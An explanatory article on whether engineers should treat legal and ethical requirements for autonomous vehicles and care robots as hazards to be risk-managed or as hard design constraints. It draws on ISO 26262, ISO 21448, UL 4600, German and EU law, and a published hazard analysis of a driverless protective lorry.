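# Ethical and legal requirements for autonomous systems: treating them as hazards or as constraints on design

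## What it means to treat a requirement as a hazard or as a constraint

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a care robot, has to obey the law and respect ethical principles as well as avoid accidents. Its engineers have to turn those obligations into something they can design and test against, in one of two main ways. They can treat a breach as a hazard, something that may lead to harm, and reduce the risk until it is low enough. Or they can treat the obligation as a constraint, a condition that rules out some designs and behaviours however useful they would be. Engineers and lawyers have argued about this choice most fully for automated driving.

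A driverless car reaches a stop sign at a junction it judges to be empty. It could stop completely, as traffic law requires, or slow to walking pace and roll through. If its engineers treat rolling through as a hazard, they will reduce the risk by improving the sensors, lowering the rolling speed and perhaps disabling rolling near schools. They will consider the work finished once the chance of hitting someone is small enough, even though the car still rolls through stop signs. If they treat the legal requirement as a constraint, the car must always stop, even if it can detect every pedestrian within half a kilometre. With poor sensors, the two approaches produce much the same car, but the designs differ more as the sensors improve.

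In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman, a safety engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, suggest that engineers can convert some legal and ethical requirements into functional requirements, but might do better to treat others as constraints on design optimisation. They cite a safety-defect recall, under the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, of a driving automation system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. They also imagine a study showing that rolling through stops prevents rear-end collisions, which would give an engineer who cared only about total injuries a reason to keep the behaviour.

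### Harm, hazard and risk in the safety standards

The hazard approach takes its vocabulary from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with dangerous malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. The main standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, and Schildbach (2018) explains its terms in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. After identifying a hazard and assessing its risk, engineers write a safety goal, a top-level requirement to prevent the hazard or reduce its effects. They then derive functional safety requirements from each goal to specify what the system must do to meet it.

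For the car at the stop sign, the hazard might be that it enters the junction without noticing someone on the crossing. The safety goal would be that the car never enters the path of a person crossing. One functional safety requirement might be that the car holds at the line until two independent sensors report the crossing clear. Neither the goal nor the requirement obliges the car to stop when nobody is there, although the law does.

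An empty junction is a difficult case for this way of thinking. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a latent hazard from a hazardous event, which occurs only when the car behaves dangerously with somebody near enough to get hurt. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the dangerous behaviour occurs, how long the car spends in places where it could cause harm, and whether anyone can still bring the situation under control. If the junction really is empty, rolling through it injures nobody, so all the risk of injury comes from occasions when the car wrongly classifies the junction as empty.

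Whether the standards cover the rolling stop depends on how each defines its terms. ISO 26262 (International Organization for Standardization, 2018) covers only hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and it defines a malfunction as a failure or a departure from what the designers intended. A car programmed to make rolling stops is behaving as its designers intended, so those stops fall outside the standard.

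ISO 21448 fills part of that gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the dangers a system can present without any fault in it. It keeps the older definition of hazard but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so the cause can now be an incomplete specification or a weak sensor (ISO, 2022). The third relevant standard, UL 4600, applies to autonomous products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition added driverless trucks to its scope (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). UL 4600 requires developers to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

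| Standard | Damage that counts | Risk that passes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Physical injury or damage to people's health | Any risk that is not "unreasonable" |
| ISO 21448 | The same | The same, with an explicit acceptance criterion |
| UL 4600 | A "loss": injury or death of people or animals, damage to property or the environment | An overall risk for the whole product that meets the level in its safety case |

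The two ISO standards rely heavily on the word "unreasonable", and both define unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers cannot compute that directly, so in practice somebody has to supply a number or a comparison. ISO 21448 gives the example of a rate of one accident per so many kilometres, which developers would derive from traffic statistics. Nolte and colleagues found another example in the UN and EU approval rules for automated vehicles, under which a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle.

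According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, UL 4600 sets no acceptable risk levels and no requirements for the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour. Whoever writes the safety case chooses the risk level, and a developer who wants a car to behave lawfully as well as safely at stop signs has to take that requirement from another source.

Safety standards also differ on whether to add risks together. Koopman and Widen observe that car makers who follow ISO 26262 tend to assess hazards one at a time and call the vehicle safe if no single hazard carries an unreasonable risk. The standard doesn't explicitly require them to calculate the total. UL 4600 strongly recommends summing the risk over the whole product. Summing shows when many small risks add up to a large one, but it can hide an increase in risk to one group. If rolling stops really did prevent rear-end collisions, the total risk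 could fall even though people on the crossing were in more danger.

On a plain reading, none of the three standards counts a broken traffic law as damage in itself. In *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, written while ISO 21448 was still a draft, Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021) doubted that the finished standard would cover whether a car follows the traffic rules, so they put this in a separate category, "behavioral safety". Koopman and Widen think people would probably see a car that automates a violation as an unreasonable risk anyway, and the phrase about societal moral concepts gives them some support. But their argument is a stretch, because where the chance of injury is close to zero, there is hardly any risk to call unreasonable.

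One solution is to broaden the definition of "harm". ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is written for committees that draft safety standards, already includes damage to property and the environment. Nolte and colleagues would also include violations of what stakeholders value, such as legality. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a roughly similar approach, under which a vehicle travels "legally" if it does so with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". On this reading, the offence is itself the harm, even at an empty junction. The definition still permits some risk of an infraction, however, so it falls short of an absolute prohibition.

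The ISO wording may still change. The new version of ISO 26262's vocabulary is a working draft, and its comment period closed on 3 March 2026.

### Objectives, penalties and constraints

"Never roll" belongs instead to the vocabulary of optimisation. An optimiser is any procedure that searches a set of options for the best one, whether it is carried out by software or by a team with a spreadsheet. The quantity it tries to minimise or maximise is the objective function.

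Suppose engineers want to minimise injuries and have three designs for a car that must merge onto a motorway. Design A goes over the speed limit when that helps it reach a gap. Design B keeps to the limit and merges briskly. Design C keeps to the limit and waits for a long gap, which annoys the drivers behind it and causes a few collisions.

| Design | Breaks the limit? | Injuries per million merges | With a penalty of 0.5 | With a penalty of 1 |
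|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| B | No | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| C | No | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

On injuries alone, design A is better than design B. An engineer who wants the speed limit to matter can add a penalty to the objective function for any design that breaks it. The optimiser then minimises J(x) + λ·v(x), where J(x) is the injuries that design x causes, v(x) is 1 if the design breaks the limit and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the penalty. With λ at 0.5, A scores 2.5, which is still better than B's 2.6. With λ at 1, A scores 3.0 and B becomes the better design. The switch comes at 0.6, which is A's advantage over B in injuries. Under a penalty, a design that breaks the rule can therefore still be chosen if it is good enough in other respects.

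When the requirement is treated as a constraint, the engineers minimise J(x) subject to v(x) = 0, which excludes A before anyone compares injury figures. B and C form the feasible set, the options that satisfy every constraint, and the optimiser picks B from it. A constraint that an option must meet before its merits are considered is an admissibility constraint. Using one meant the engineers didn't have to decide how many injuries a broken speed limit is worth. But on these figures the lawful choice results in 0.6 extra injuries per million merges, and whoever imposed the constraint has accepted them.

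Constraints can also rule out every design. If we add a second rule, that the car must never make a following driver brake hard, and B and C both break it, the feasible set is empty. The problem is then infeasible, and optimising cannot produce an answer until someone changes a rule or comes up with a fourth design.

Both treatments can set hard limits, because engineers can put a fixed ceiling on risk. "No more than 2.7 injuries per million merges" is a constraint, and it excludes C. But it admits both A and B, so the optimiser can still choose A, which speeds. A requirement can therefore be absolute and still permit the offence, if what it limits is injury. Treating a legal or ethical requirement as a constraint means limiting the breach itself rather than the harm that may follow from it.

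### Choosing a design and choosing an action

In the motorway example, the engineers made the choice before any car left the factory. An automated car also makes choices on the road. Several times a second, its planning software compares possible paths for the next few seconds and selects one, usually by scoring each path on factors such as collision risk, comfort and progress. Both kinds of choice are optimisation, and an instruction such as "never roll" can apply to either.

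The difference lies partly in the time and information each optimiser has. Engineers at design time have months, along with simulations, test drives and crash statistics, so they can estimate what a design will do across a whole fleet, and to whom. The running car has a fraction of a second and its sensor readings. Engineers settle the driving policy in advance, which ISO 21448 defines as the "strategy and rules defining acceptable actions at the vehicle level", and the car applies it at each junction. In the recall that Koopman and Widen cite, the makers had already permitted the rolling when they wrote the software.

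A design constraint need not be implemented as a hard constraint in the car's planning software. Suppose a company decides that it will ship no software that rolls through stop signs. Its engineers could have the planner discard every path that crosses the line before the car has stopped. Or they could keep those paths and attach a penalty large enough that the planner never chooses one in testing. The two versions may behave identically in tests, but in an untested situation, such as a lorry closing fast from behind, the benefit of rolling through may outweigh the penalty. People would disagree about whether that is a defect or good sense, but a company that has promised its cars will never roll through stop signs ought to know which version it has built.

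Even a strict constraint applies only to the world as the car represents it. If a branch hides a stop sign from the camera, the planner can satisfy the rule "never roll through a stop sign" and still drive across the intersection without stopping. Under ISO 21448, this may be a performance insufficiency, a limit on what the equipment can do. It makes sense to assess it as a risk, by asking how often the car will miss a sign and what happens when it does. A requirement that starts out as a constraint can therefore also leave engineers with a hazard to manage.

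Other requirements make sense only at design time. One example is a rule that a new system must not make roads safer for people in cars by making them more dangerous for people on foot. A single car at a single junction cannot check whether it complies, because the rule concerns totals over thousands of vehicles and many months. Only the people who choose the design, and who later decide whether to keep it on the road, can apply the rule.

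## Reading a law or ethical principle to see which form it calls for

Lawmakers and ethics committees often choose between the hazard form and the constraint form by their wording. "Acceptable", "reasonable" and "balance" allow engineers to weigh a risk against something else, as they do in hazard analysis, while "prohibited" does not. Some of the main texts on automated driving use both kinds of wording, occasionally in neighbouring sentences, so engineers have to read them clause by clause.

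### The German ethics code of 2017

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, wrote twenty ethical rules for automated driving. Under rule 2, the authorities may license automated vehicles only if the vehicles are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a condition the Commission called a "positive balance of risks". Under rule 3, risks that engineers cannot remove do not rule out licensing as long as that balance holds. The authorities may therefore license a system that kills some people if human drivers would have killed more.

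Rule 9 does not allow that comparison. When an accident is unavoidable, the car may not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. The Commission called any such distinction "strictly prohibited" and set no threshold below which it would be tolerable. A manufacturer whose software favoured younger people could not defend it by showing that it saved more years of life.

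The Commission was cautious about bans like this, observing that a modern constitutional state resorts to absolute prohibitions only in borderline cases, such as the torture of prisoners, where the act conflicts with the constitution whatever its consequences. It treated the sacrifice of innocent people in much the same way, following a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on shooting down hijacked aircraft.

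Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although the next sentence allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The Ethics Commission reconciled the two by considering what is known when the decision is made. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in an accident, so programming that lowers the risk to every road user equally is then in everyone's interest, including that of the person the car later injures. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who could not have been identified in advance. But it refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several others once the people in danger are identifiable. Its members could not agree about cases where several people are in imminent danger and the car can only affect how many die, and they recommended further study.

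This distinction is hard to maintain in software. An engineer writes "steer towards the smaller group" long before any accident, when nobody is identifiable, so the instruction can be seen as general risk reduction. But the car carries it out when the people at risk are identifiable, and it can then be seen as sacrificing them. The condition of equal benefit is more practical, since engineers can at least estimate whether a policy lowers the risk for cyclists as much as for passengers.

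Rule 7 ranks preventing injury to a person above preventing damage to property or animals, so a car must accept any amount of such damage if that prevents an injury. The Commission had doubts about this too, because damage to property might mean an oil spill from a tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, either of which could hurt people. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would give the right result in most cases.

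The Ethics Commission applied similar reasoning to care robots. A robot may lay out a patient's medication but may not force the patient to take it, even for the patient's own good. A hazard analysis that counted missed doses as harm would favour a robot that used force, if force reduced missed doses. The Commission considers such a robot unacceptable however effective it is, because patients must keep the right to refuse.

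Even the Commission's firmest language applied only to some parties. The Commission classed any killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong, but it compared the manufacturer to a company whose airbag inflates improperly and kills someone. The death is still a wrong, yet the company isn't liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect to minimise the risk. Engineers therefore need to check whom a clause binds as well as how strict it sounds.

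### How the German Road Traffic Act took up the ban

Parts of the code became law in July 2021. The government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), inserted sections on driverless vehicles into the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e requires the vehicle's equipment to be able to obey the traffic rules that apply to driving and to include an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If some damage is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and put human life first. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not give anyone more or less weight because of personal characteristics.

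In the memorandum attached to the bill, the government credited the Ethics Commission with these provisions and repeated its examples of age, gender and physical or mental condition. It preferred general limits to instructions for particular dilemmas, because any list of dilemmas would have gaps. The legislators did not carry over the ban on offsetting. Section 1e neither forbids nor requires a car to steer towards the smaller group. Under an ordinance of June 2022, a car that can save its occupants only by endangering people outside may not treat those people's protection as less important.

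Section 1f of the same law uses the hazard form. The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment and show the authorities how it did so and that it has protected the vehicle's critical elements against the dangers it found. Those dangers depend on the assessment, whereas the ban on personal characteristics applies regardless of what the assessment finds.

The duty to obey traffic rules is closer to a constraint. According to the memorandum to the Bundestag bill, a vehicle that cannot obey a rule is not exempt from it, and its operator may not use it in places where the rule would cause trouble. This might exclude areas with unguarded level crossings or adjoining farm and forest tracks. In the terms of the motorway example, the legislators kept the constraint and accepted a smaller feasible set. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a rule, it must put itself into a safe state, and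 a human supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre.

The legislators treated the rules on seat belts and loads differently. The government saw no sign at the time that a vehicle could check these with its own sensors, so the vehicle's keeper must arrange for people to follow them. This duty concerns how the keeper runs the service, and no change to the planning software would satisfy it.

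In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) describe the law as a cautious first step that leaves many ethical questions open. They think it probably follows the Constitutional Court and the Ethics Commission, on which Lütge had sat, in rejecting trade-offs between lives. But they want legislators to say so explicitly, because developers need a clear answer and companies lack the moral legitimacy to supply one.

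### Risk duties and prohibitions in other laws

The EU's AI Act sorts whole systems the way the German texts sort clauses. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) describes the European Commission's 2021 proposal as a pyramid. Low-risk systems are at the base and carry few obligations. High-risk systems are in the middle, and their providers must manage the risks, test the systems and design them for human oversight. Prohibited practices, such as social scoring of citizens by public authorities, are at the top.

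The final Act of 2024 kept this structure. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life and to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Article 5 contains the prohibitions, including one on social scoring that applies even if the provider shows that its system is accurate.

The prohibitions have exceptions and conditions, however. In the proposal that Urquhart and colleagues analysed, police could use live facial recognition in public places only when it was "strictly necessary" for purposes such as averting a threat to public safety. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people covered only systems that caused, or were likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. Someone therefore had to estimate the likelihood of harm to know whether the ban applied.

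Urquhart and colleagues conclude that the proposal treats trustworthiness as essentially risk management, including the management of risks to fundamental rights. An engineer who follows this approach records discrimination as one risk among others and reduces its probability. The German code, by contrast, forbids building a car that selects victims by age, no matter how rarely it would have to make that choice.

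The AI Act's original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 and added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Cars fall largely outside Article 9 because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval legislation.

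The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats even lawfulness as a matter of risk, since it tolerates a low risk of infractions. The Act also requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In a 2020 framework document quoted by Kriebitz and colleagues, the UN's vehicle-regulation body similarly wrote that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". A company that sells the same car in Germany and Britain could therefore face a constraint requiring the car to obey stop signs in Germany, and a limit on the risk that it disobeys them in Britain.

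### Four questions for sorting a requirement

Wording won't settle every case. Many ethical principles have no statute behind them, and many statutes predate automated vehicles. Engineers can sort a requirement by asking four questions about it:

1. Does one breach harm an identifiable person?
2. Can anyone estimate the probability and severity of the harm?
3. Does the source of the requirement allow weighing it against benefits?
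4. Does the duty concern one manoeuvre, a pattern over a fleet, or a decision during development?

A hazard analysis leaves out a requirement whose breach usually hurts nobody, such as stopping at an empty junction, unless somebody writes it as a constraint. It also leaves out a ban on choosing a victim by age, because the number of people injured is the same whichever person the car hits.

Nobody can tell whether a risk is low enough without a rough estimate of its size. In 2017 the Ethics Commission acknowledged that cars did not yet have the information to predict reliably how badly an accident would hurt the people involved. Engineers can make cautious estimates, but a constraint on behaviour is sometimes easier to check. For example, an inspector can look for code that uses a person's age without knowing how often the car will crash.

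When the answers conflict, engineers should usually go by whether the law or principle allows weighing. Being able to estimate a risk easily does not mean they are permitted to weigh it against benefits. If traffic law contains no exception for harmless rolling stops, for example, a company that weighs the benefits of rolling is adding one itself.

The last question determines where the requirement applies. A rule about one manoeuvre can go into the driving policy and the planning software. A rule about a fleet needs statistics from many vehicles, and a rule about development binds the managers who decide what to build and where to test it.

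| Requirement | One breach harms an identifiable person? | Probability and severity estimable? | Source allows weighing? | What the duty concerns | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at stop signs | Usually not | Yes | Generally not, though the UK tolerates a low risk of infractions | One manoeuvre | **Both** |
| Yield to emergency vehicles | Sometimes, if help arrives late | Partly | Not on whether to yield, but the driver judges how | One manoeuvre | **Both** |
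| Do not weigh people by personal traits | Yes, though the number of injuries may not change | Poorly | No | A development decision that takes effect in one manoeuvre | Constraint |
| Do not raise pedestrian deaths | No single death shows a breach | Yes, over enough distance | Depends on the source | A pattern over a fleet | **Both** |
| Do not concentrate road tests in poor districts | Only if a test car hits someone | Partly | No settled source | A development decision | Constraint |

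None of the five can be treated as a hazard alone, but all five are legal or ethical duties that people worry a hazard analysis will miss. Other legal requirements fit the hazard form well. For example, Section 1e of the German law also requires a secure radio link, and a car that loses it must put itself into a safe state, which is already very close to a functional safety requirement.

### Where lawyers and ethicists would dispute the sorting

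A rule that cars must stop at stop signs calls for both a constraint on what the engineers permit and a hazard analysis for the signs the car fails to see. A British lawyer might object that the constraint is unnecessary, because the Automated Vehicles Act already treats an infraction as something to keep at an acceptably low rate. Germany's section 1e has no such tolerance, but it requires equipment that is *able* to obey the rules, and a manufacturer could argue that a car which occasionally misses a sign still has that ability. This argument is much stronger for a car that misses a stop sign than for one programmed to roll through it.

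The rule "always make way for emergency vehicles" is easy to state as a constraint but hard to turn into a manoeuvre, because the right response may be to pull over, to speed up and clear a junction, or to stay put. The memorandum to the Bundestag bill mentions that a vehicle may be unable to follow rules that depend on communication or interaction with other road users, and yielding to an ambulance looks like a good example. Engineers can count how often a car fails to yield, but they will have more trouble estimating how a minute's delay affects a patient they know nothing about. It therefore makes sense to forbid any policy that ignores sirens and to treat slow or clumsy yielding as a hazard. Lawyers could still disagree about whether a car that stops dead in front of an ambulance has broken the rule or followed it badly.

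The German law doesn't define "personal trait," so even its ban on using such traits, which looks like the clearest constraint in the table, is open to interpretation. Kriebitz and colleagues give the example of a car that must hit either a jaywalker or someone obeying the law, and they doubt that obedience to traffic rules is a characteristic comparable to age or ethnicity. If it is, the car must ignore who broke the rules; if it isn't, a manufacturer could program the car to protect the law-abiding person, which many people would find fair.

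A harder case is a car that detects some people less reliably than others. Suppose its cameras recognise adults on foot at 60 metres but wheelchair users only at 40. Nobody designed the car to give wheelchair users less weight, but they are in more danger. Section 1e applies to systems that *provide for* weighting by personal characteristics, which on a plain reading means deliberate weighting. A lawyer could therefore classify the detection gap as an ordinary hazard and ask only that the company reduce it. An ethicist concerned with the effect on people crossing may see little difference between deliberate weighting and the detection gap, and would want a constraint on the gap as well.

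The rule about pedestrian deaths depends most on which text an engineer starts from. Under rule 2 of the German code, a fall in total harm is enough to justify a licence, so a policy that saved ten passengers and killed one extra pedestrian could qualify. Rule 9 weighs against such a policy, because it says that people who take part in creating the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". It is debatable whether this protects pedestrians, since both section 1e and the 2022 ordinance mention people taking part in traffic separately from uninvolved people, and someone crossing a road is arguably taking part in traffic. A lawyer could use that wording to argue that rule 9 does not cover pedestrians. An ethicist would probably reply that a person on foot creates almost none of the danger. The Commission's condition that programming should lower everyone's risk equally also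 supports a separate limit for pedestrians. Engineers need hazard methods to estimate pedestrian deaths and a constraint to prevent gains for passengers from being used to justify them.

The constraint on road tests has the weakest legal basis. German authorities must approve each area where a driverless vehicle operates, but none of the conditions in section 1e concerns residents' income. The argument for the constraint is ethical, because residents of a test district face more of the risk from unfinished software, while the benefits of the finished product go to everyone. A company might answer that these districts have the worst bus services and would gain most from driverless taxis. Ethicists would disagree about whether that gain can compensate residents who never agreed to the tests, and adopting the constraint settles the question against the company in advance. The constraint also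 can't exclude anything until somebody defines "poor" and "concentrate", for example by capping each district's share of test miles at its share of the city's population.

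## Converting a requirement into a hazard and a functional safety requirement

To treat a requirement as a hazard, engineers apply the hazard analysis and risk assessment procedure from ISO 26262. They name a loss and the behaviour that could cause it, list the situations in which that behaviour would matter, and rate each combination for severity, exposure and controllability. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorously the engineers must work on the resulting safety goal and functional safety requirements.

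Car makers usually keep the results of their hazard analyses confidential, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) gives the whole analysis of a driverless lorry. The lorry shields road workers from traffic by driving along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h with nobody on board. A human drives it to and from the site.

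### A published hazard analysis

The team used a written description of the lorry's job to identify its functions, such as braking, steering and detecting obstacles. For each function, they asked how it could go wrong and when this would hurt somebody. Sudden braking is harmless in an empty depot, so they rated the case in which the lorry suddenly brakes fully on the way to the site and a car close behind runs into it.

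They rated its severity S2, on a scale from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), because they expected the following driver to wear a seat belt and brake by instinct. They rated exposure, which measures how often the situation arises, at E4, the top of the scale, because every job includes the drive. Controllability measures whether the people involved can still avoid the harm, and runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The team chose C3 and described a typical tailgater as driving 35 metres behind, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s².

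The stopping distances support that rating. At 90 km/h, the tailgater needs about 90 metres to stop. A lorry braking at, say, 7 m/s² stops in about 45 metres, which leaves the car only 80 metres, so the car hits the lorry. If the lorry brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 78 metres, which leaves the car 113 metres, and an attentive driver can stop in time. The team listed this gentler braking as a separate entry and rated it C2.

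ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into a level with a lookup table, but adding them gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is "QM" (quality management), meaning the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. A zero on any scale rules out an integrity level, and Stolte and colleagues mark those rows QM too.

| What goes wrong | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
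|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lorry steers sharply into the traffic | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| It brakes at full force with a car close behind | S2 | E4 | C3 | ASIL C |
| It drifts slowly into the right-hand lane and a car hits it | S3 | E4 | C1 | ASIL B |
| The display shows the wrong operating mode, and the lorry later drifts into the lane | S2 | E4 | C1 | ASIL A |
| It fails to react to a person standing in front of a stopped vehicle | S2 | E2 | C1 | QM |
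| It bumps into a stopped vehicle with people inside | S0 | E2 | C3 | QM |
| It stops in an acceleration lane | S2 | E4 | C0 | QM |

Failing to react to a person gets no ASIL, although it sounds like one of the worst failures in the table. The situation is rare, and the lorry is slow enough for the person to step aside. The team still wrote a safety goal that the lorry must detect and stop for people and vehicles in its path, but engineers can meet it with ordinary quality procedures.

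Other drivers' law-breaking affects the ratings. The team justified the C3 rating for sudden braking by observing that drivers on German motorways often speed and follow too closely. But no column records law-breaking by the lorry. For the stop in an acceleration lane, the team considered whether merging drivers could avoid a collision, but not whether the lorry was allowed to stop there.

Some rules also enter the analysis as assumptions. The operating instructions forbid running the lorry without a leading vehicle, so the team rated that situation E0. This lowered the row to QM, although the team had rated the possible collision S3. In effect, the analysis relied on people obeying the prohibition to avoid the danger.

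Once a row has an integrity level, the engineers write a safety goal for it. The goal for sudden braking was to prevent the brakes from operating unintentionally. One functional safety requirement might be that the brake controller ignores commands from the automation while a human is driving. Each requirement inherits the goal's level, and so does each component that must fulfil it.

Engineers can shift this burden from one safety goal to another. An early version of the analysis had one goal, that the lorry must never cross the edge of the hard shoulder, and its ASIL D rating applied to the sensors, the control logic and the steering. The team then added a second goal, which limited how far the automation could turn the wheels. With this limit, a faulty lorry would drift sideways at only about 0.4 metres per second, and other drivers would have time to react. The new goal was rated ASIL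 D, and the original goal fell to ASIL B. The team also dropped a plan to let the lorry use the right-hand lane to get round obstacles, because it was too difficult for the project's budget.

### The stop sign, with and without a pedestrian

The rolling stop can go through the same steps. Suppose a car fails to register a pedestrian because of a fault and rolls through a stop sign at 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h). The loss is an injury to the pedestrian, and the hazardous behaviour is entering the junction while someone is crossing. S2 is a reasonable severity rating, since Stolte and colleagues expected severe but not fatal injuries from a lorry moving at a similar speed. Exposure is E4 if the car meets people at stop signs on almost every trip. An engineer might choose C3 for controllability, because a pedestrian who sees a car slowing down will expect it to stop. The three class numbers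 add up to 9, so the safety goal of keeping out of the pedestrian's path gets ASIL C.

Another engineer could reasonably choose lower ratings. Stolte and colleagues gave C1 to the person in front of the lorry, who could step aside, and a pedestrian facing a car at walking pace can often do the same. C1 would lower the total to 7, or ASIL A. If the car also works mainly in the countryside, where exposure might be E3, the total is 6 and no ASIL applies. The danger to a pedestrian who fails to jump clear is the same under all of these ratings.

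If the junction is empty, nobody can be hurt, so severity is S0 and no integrity level follows, whatever the exposure. The row would look much like the ones that Stolte and colleagues marked "No Hazard". The analysis therefore leaves out the duty to stop, although nobody decided that the law was unimportant.

The legal requirement could still be kept elsewhere in the process. Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues point out in *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies* that under ISO 26262 engineers record legal requirements when they define the system, before they look for hazards. If that definition includes "the car stops at every stop sign", rolling through one is a malfunction because the car is not doing what its designers intended. But at an empty junction the malfunction still rates S0, so the engineers would give it no more rigour than a faulty seat heater. And if the company wants its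 cars to roll through stop signs, it can leave the requirement out of the definition, and no step in the risk assessment will reveal that it is missing.

### An ambulance behind a stopped car

Some legal duties convert much better. Suppose a sensor fails on a driverless taxi in a narrow street, and the taxi stops, as its safety design requires, with an ambulance behind it. A conventional analysis treats stopping as the safe outcome. Stolte and colleagues, for example, marked the case where the lorry stops on the hard shoulder with its warning lights on as "No Hazard".

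The result changes if delay counts as a loss. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander count delay as a loss when a traffic jam holds up an ambulance several streets away and the patient suffers, and when an automated vehicle fails to recognise an emergency vehicle and does not pull over. This is compatible with ISO 26262, whose definition of harm doesn't require the car to touch the person who suffers.

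An analysis of the taxi might look like this, with illustrative ratings:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | A patient dies or gets worse because help arrives late |
| Hazardous behaviour | The stopped taxi stays in the way of an emergency vehicle |
| Situation | A narrow street with parked cars on both sides |
| Severity | S3, because some patients can die within minutes |
| Exposure | E2, because one taxi meets this situation only a few times a year |
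| Controllability | C3, because the crew cannot drive round it |
| Integrity level | ASIL B |
| Safety goal | The taxi must not block an emergency vehicle for more than 30 seconds |
| Functional safety requirements | After losing a sensor, the taxi can still steer and drive to the kerb; it recognises a siren while stationary; a remote operator can move it within 20 seconds |

On a wide road the crew could drive round the taxi, so controllability would be C1 and the total only 6. The narrow street therefore justifies the extra engineering. The engineers also don't have to predict how a short delay would affect an unknown patient, because they can rate the severity for a seriously ill one.

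The duty to make way contains no 30-second allowance, but the safety goal covers almost everything the duty covers, including ambulances whose patients would have come to no harm. The taxi cannot tell how ill a patient is, so its engineers have to make it give way to every ambulance. A car with good sensors, however, can tell that a junction is empty, so its engineers can protect every pedestrian while letting the car ignore the stop sign whenever nobody is there. Converting a duty into a hazard therefore tends to preserve the duty when the system cannot distinguish harmless breaches from harmful ones.

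### Ethical hazards

Counting delay adds one item to the list of losses, and BS 8611 adds many more. BS 8611 is a standard on the ethical design of robots, published by the British Standards Institution in 2016 and revised in 2023. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) explains the standard's terms. Ethical harm includes anything likely to damage people's mental well-being, society or the environment, and an ethical hazard is something that could cause such harm. An ethical risk assessment extends ordinary hazard analysis to these harms.

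Suppose a care robot reminds a patient with dementia to take her tablets and chats with her, and she comes to believe that it is a person who is fond of her. On the car makers' scale this is S0, because nobody is injured. The steps used for the taxi work just as well here, though. Under BS 8611, engineers could record the deception as an ethical hazard, set a goal that patients know they are dealing with a machine, and derive a requirement that the robot say that it is a machine at the start of every conversation.

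Rating the hazard is harder because there is no obvious equivalent of severity class S2 for being deceived. The engineers would have to invent a scale and then decide how much deception is acceptable. A rolling stop at an empty junction is also hard to rate. One could argue that its severity is above zero because a fleet of cars ignoring stop signs damages respect for traffic law, which is a societal harm. But a single rolling stop does so little damage that an engineer could still rate it as negligible.

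Luckcuck argues that designers should remove ethical hazards from the finished system, and that leaving ethical harms to emerge in use is "by definition, unethical". Taken literally, that is a constraint, because it excludes any design that still contains the hazard. Designers could not always meet this constraint, since some ethical harms depend on how people come to use a robot and only appear later. Luckcuck also suggests fitting an "ethical black box", which records what the system sensed and its internal state so that investigators can examine its decisions after a failure.

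### From an ethical aim to a safety requirement

Menon and Alexander widen the method differently. British law requires developers to reduce a system's overall risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Several designs can pass this test while balancing the individual risks differently. For instance, more sensitive obstacle detection misses fewer people but makes a car brake more often for objects that aren't there, which can cause a collision. Choosing between the designs is partly an ethical decision, and developers have rarely recorded their reasons for it.

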